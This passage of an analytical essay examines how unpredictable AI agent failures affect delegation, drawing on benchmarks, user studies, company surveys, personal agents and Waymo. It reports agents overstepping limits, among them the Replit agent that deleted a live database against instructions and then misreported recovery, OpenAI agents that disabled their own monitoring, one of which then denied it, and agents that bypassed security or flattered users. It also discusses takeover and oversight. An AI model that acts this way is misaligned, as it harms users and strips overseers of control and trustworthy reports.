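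Even so, Epoch's results mostly favour the view that agents simply fail too often, since no model in the November test met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Occasional failures were acceptable there, perhaps because a person can spot a bad chart at a glance.

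The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work, has a larger sample and shows faster progress. It gives agents real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. By November 2026 it had reached 41.3% with Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

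Knowing in advance which projects an AI agent will complete successfully would have been worth almost nothing when the success rate was 2.5%, because there was almost nothing to delegate, but it would be worth a great deal at today's 41.3%. A client with that foresight would delegate about four projects in ten and lose nothing on the rest. Without it, a client who delegated every project without checking the work would come out ahead only if a failure cost less than about 0.7 times what a success is worth. If the success rate doubled to about 83%, and a failure cost as much as a success was worth, a client with no foresight would gain about 0.65 times the value of a success per project, more than the 0.41 that a client with perfect foresight would gain today.

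## What users delegate in practice, and what happens when it goes wrong

Unreliability is the concern about AI that users mention most often, yet the people who mention it keep using AI. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 26.7% of them raised unreliability as a concern, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). By a broader count, 37% described AI's mistakes as getting in the way of good decisions, and 79% of these people had seen this happen themselves.

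Anthropic's category covers invented facts, fake citations, inaccuracy and the burden of checking. It combines people who think AI is wrong too often with people who can't tell which of its answers are wrong, so the survey can't separate these two reasons for being reluctant to delegate. One American respondent did single out the lack of warning signs, complaining that frequent, confident mistakes amount to a "fact-check tax". Without those signs, users have to check the right answers as well as the wrong ones.

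People can worry about a tool and still rely on it. Nearly half of the lawyers in the survey had run into unreliable answers themselves, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits to their decisions. The survey can't show how many people avoid AI because it is unreliable, since all the participants were active Claude users.

### What users do after a failure

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of failures. They left out cases where an agent simply could not do the task and kept those where it behaved in a way the user had not expected, such as making changes nobody had asked for or reporting work it had not done.

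In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users read short scenarios based on these posts. Each rated five kinds of failure from 1 to 5 on how serious they were, how easy they would be to notice, and how willing the user would be to delegate again afterwards.

People who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again than people who thought the failure plausible but had never experienced it. They also rated it 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice.

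This looks like the reverse of algorithm aversion, in which people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less likely to choose it. Control may explain some of the difference, because someone using an agent can undo its work, change its instructions and try again, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to accept or refuse the model for all the forecasts at once. Failures may also seem worse when people imagine them. Mittal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave more weight to a risk they had read about than to the same risk learned from experience. If that happened here, some of the fear of unpredictable errors comes from unfamiliarity and should fade with use.

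But we can't conclude from this sample that failures make people more willing to delegate. Mittal and colleagues recruited people who already delegated often, so the sample left out anyone who had given up on agents after a disaster. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do imperfectly.

One participant, whose agent had gone beyond the task, looked through the full list of changes, discarded them all and made the fix by hand. This person now spells out the limits of each task and reads the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another didn't use the agent's overcomplicated work, and now limits its time and forbids it to write code until they have agreed on what to build. Both said they would probably delegate again.

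New instructions were the most common long-term remedy, making up 36% of those proposed. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority, and to check its work by hand when it had misreported what it did. Each remedy moved some of the work back to the user. One Reddit user described supervising an agent so closely that the job took several times longer than doing it alone.

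Hidden failures seem to worry people most. Across the 23 kinds of failure, people tended to give higher seriousness ratings to those they expected to be harder to notice (the correlation between noticeability and seriousness was −0.61). People were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed security controls, averaging 2.14 out of 5. This supports the idea that a lack of warning matters more than the number of errors. However, a failure deters only people who find out about it. Of the 17 people who rated security bypasses, only 5 knew they had experienced one, and others may have had one without noticing.

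Users also have trouble recalling the failures they notice, which makes it hard for them to learn where an agent fails. When Mittal and colleagues first asked participants to recall a failure, only about half could describe a specific one. After reading the scenarios, participants recognised many more from their own experience. Of those asked about excessively flattering or apologetic agents, 81% had encountered one, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

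### How companies limit their agents

Companies can keep better records than individuals, and they have more to lose. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main results cover 86 agents that were in use or on trial with real users. Of these, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five.

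Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the sequence. Another investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated copy of the system where automatic tests checked every change.

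The builders named reliability as their biggest challenge. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was ranked as the top priority by 38% of them, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But Pan and colleagues use "reliability" to mean consistently correct behaviour over time, which an agent can lack because it fails often or because it fails erratically.

Limiting the number of steps helps with both problems. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right and one mistake ruins the task. It will complete ten steps correctly 82% of the time, but fifty steps only 36% of the time. Shorter runs therefore fail less often. A person also sees the work before a mistake has spread far, wherever it occurs. If a team knew which step would fail, it could have a reviewer check that step and let the agent do the rest alone.

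Some teams try to direct their reviewers this way. A second AI model scores its confidence in each of the agent's answers, and experts review the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. In the interviews, teams also said they limit the agent's steps partly because it tends to plan differently from run to run, and partly because of the problem's difficulty and the time it takes. This is direct evidence that inconsistency restricts delegation, though it doesn't show how much.

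The limits affected how much companies delegated more than whether they delegated at all. Among builders who had compared an agent with ordinary software or human work, 83% preferred the agent. The main analysis leaves out agents that never reached users, so failures are mostly missing here too. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all companies. The agents ran on 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4.1, so companies may well allow more than ten steps now.

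### Whether oversight loosens with experience

Software developers have gone furthest in letting agents work alone. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. When Anthropic studied how users supervise the agent, it asked permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, people also interrupted the agent more often, rising from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next).

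Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which fits this account. But the rise in interruptions could also mean that more goes wrong when nobody approves the steps. Users who reach 750 sessions must also have liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have been more trusting from the start.

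Between autumn 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Growth was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a better model. If the error rate had been the only thing holding users back, a new model that made fewer errors should have produced a jump. Steady growth is closer to what Gans's model implies, with users slowly learning what an agent can already do. Anthropic also thinks its models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

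This evidence is suggestive at best. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic was improving the product and gaining new users over the same period.

Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions, such as running a piece of code, by agents its customers had built. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. People mostly delegate work they can undo, as both explanations predict. More surprisingly, people supervised harder work less. They appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step of a long task becomes impractical and because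 experienced users bring more of the complex tasks.

Even when people approve each step, they may not be checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off. Most requests concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate is partly reasonable. To measure how much attention people were paying, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

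The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to promote an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline during a session is much like the complacency of the busy operators in the cockpit experiments.

People pay more attention when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. A plan takes a minute to read and may reveal a misunderstanding that would spoil an hour's work, whereas users learn almost nothing from the fortieth request to run a routine command. So users relax their oversight unevenly, giving up the most tedious checks first.

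In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team plans, so users on those plans now delegate much of the checking as well as the work.

### Millions of personal agents

Consumers have been much quicker to hand over tasks than the companies in the 2025 survey. Meta launched Muse in September 2026 as a personal agent that makes bookings, purchases and deals on the user's behalf (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

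Many users of Meta's Muse agent trusted it with money. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand led Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. About a quarter of the people who set up Muse now use it every day, according to Zuckerberg's remarks in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). Among engaged users who had bought something through the agent, more than a quarter spent over $200 per purchase on average. Many users also connected Muse to their email and calendars, which Zuckerberg took as a sign that they trusted its security.

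OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can also send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

Nobody could have used Muse for more than six weeks when Meta announced these figures, so its users can have had only a rough idea of where it fails. They delegated to it anyway, which is a problem for any strong version of the claim that unpredictability keeps people from using agents. It is equally a problem for the rival view, because new users had little way of knowing the average error rate either.

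The number of accounts overstates how much people have delegated, though. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that only 30% of US users were still using Muse after seven days, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Sensor Tower also estimated that Meta spent 39% of its October advertising budget on Muse, so many people may have signed up out of curiosity. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people were giving the agent at least one instruction a week, according to internal data described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

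These figures also don't separate delegation from assistance, because they don't measure how often users confirm a purchase before the agent makes it. The people who left could have been disappointed by errors or had no use for a personal agent.

Most of these tasks also have fairly low stakes. A shopper can often return the wrong pair of shoes, and a badly chosen restaurant spoils only one evening. In Gans's model, a user with a high tolerance for error delegates everything without knowing where the AI fails, so users can be enthusiastic about Muse while companies are cautious about insurance claims and live databases. But users who connect their email accounts may be taking a larger risk than they realise, because one message sent to the wrong person can do lasting damage.

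### Failures that made the news

In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses. Lemkin wrote in public posts that he had told the agent to make no changes without permission, and that it then wrongly told him the data could not be restored. He had given that instruction because he foresaw that the agent might make unwanted changes, but he did not foresee that it would ignore the instruction. Replit kept offering the agent and announced that it would separate test databases from live ones, which makes deletions much less damaging but doesn't prevent them.

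In June 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Australians covered by the scheme had not delegated anything to the agent, so being cautious about their own use of AI could not have protected them.

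OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Soon afterwards it described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Users are unlikely to be able to predict failures that the developer can't explain even afterwards.

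Users did not broadly retreat from delegating after these incidents. Replit's customers still had an agent, and OpenAI later offered Dots to many more people.

Incident reports can't show how risky delegation is, because they don't count the times when nothing went wrong. OpenAI's 19 cases would mean a rate of about one in 500 if they came from 10,000 runs, but less than one in 5 million if they came from 100 million. The reports also leave out failures that nobody noticed. They are more useful for showing which kinds of error surprise people. In these cases, people were often surprised that an agent had ignored or misread a limit on what it was allowed to do.

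### Driving within limits

For Waymo's driverless taxis, uneventful trips are counted as well as crashes. Passengers delegate the driving completely, on more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

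Waymo decides where its cars may drive, so passengers don't need to know where the cars are likely to fail. Alibaba similarly sorted customers' chats before its agent saw them. This arrangement depends on the company knowing where its system is likely to fail, and Waymo's knowledge turned out to be incomplete. On 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. After the ban, it paused its driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

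Despite the good average record, Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways after California acted on one recognisable kind of failure that had occurred there. Waymo left the rest of the service running. This is one of the clearest real cases in which local reliability determined what people could delegate. The known boundary was useful because without it the choice would have been between stopping every car and accepting the risk.

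Restricting an office agent to tasks it can handle is harder than restricting a Waymo car to certain roads. Anyone can tell a freeway from a city street, but it is much less obvious beforehand which request will depend on an unstated rule or a misleading file. Waymo also has records from millions of miles of driving and a regulator with the power to stop it, while someone who asks a personal agent to sort out an insurance dispute has no such records or regulator.

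### Whether unreliability slows dangerous uses

*AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay in the newsletter arachnemag, argues that unreliability might protect society from some of AI's dangers if people won't delegate to agents they can't rely on. The essay distinguishes capability, what a model can do at its best, from reliability, what it typically does. Drawing on work by Rabanser and colleagues and on ten other benchmarks, it argues that reliability is poor and has improved more slowly than capability. Companies therefore can't hand over even moderately complex work without expensive checking.

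From this, arachnemag infers that AI is unlikely to replace most office workers in the foreseeable future. It also infers that a system unable to do office work will not manage the thousands or millions of precise steps it would need to seize power. The essay cites a study of 100,000 developers as a sign that the gap already matters. In that study, coding agents raised coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%, and had no appreciable effect on how much people used the resulting apps.

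The opposing argument is that competition and convenience will lead people to use unreliable systems anyway. Catalini and colleagues similarly expect firms to use agents even where checking costs too much. A firm that waits for better evidence may lose customers to one that doesn't. Individuals face a milder version of the same temptation whenever an agent interrupts them to ask for permission.

There is evidence that unpredictable failure limits delegation: the companies stopped their agents after ten steps, only a small share of agents' actions were irreversible, and Waymo withdrew from freeways. In most of these cases, whoever could stop the agent would suffer if it failed and was likely to find out quickly. The effect looks weaker where those conditions don't hold. Claude Code's users approve nearly every request, personal agents acquired millions of users before anyone had much experience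 with them, and the Medicare breach affected people who had no say in whether the agent ran.

The evidence for convenience is stronger than the evidence for competition. Meta's advertising and OpenAI's move to a cheaper plan show that the companies compete for users, but not that either lowered its safety standards to win them. Convenience doesn't always reduce safety. Anthropic's automatic check spares users the interruptions and, in the company's own tests, caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

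The brake argument also treats two kinds of harm as one. Frequent mistakes would hinder an AI system that tried to take power, because it would have to get many things right, but a single mistake can cause an accident. The agent that deleted Lemkin's database didn't need to be reliable to do harm, and a less reliable agent would have been more dangerous to him. Unreliability can therefore make a takeover less likely and accidents more likely, so how far it protects anyone depends on which of these is the greater worry.

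Even against deliberate harm, an agent's unreliability offers less protection than it seems to, because the agent can often try again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and failures have no consequences, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time. Mistakes limit an agent mainly when they are irreversible or alert someone who can stop it.

The essay's account of current ability is also quickly becoming outdated. It dates from June 2026 and cites a benchmark of long office projects on which the best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 3% of tasks. In November, Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5's success rate on a different test, the Remote Labor Index. arachnemag admits being quite uncertain how reliability will develop. If reliability keeps improving, companies will have less reason to limit their agents, and the remaining errors will reach people who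 are used to not checking.
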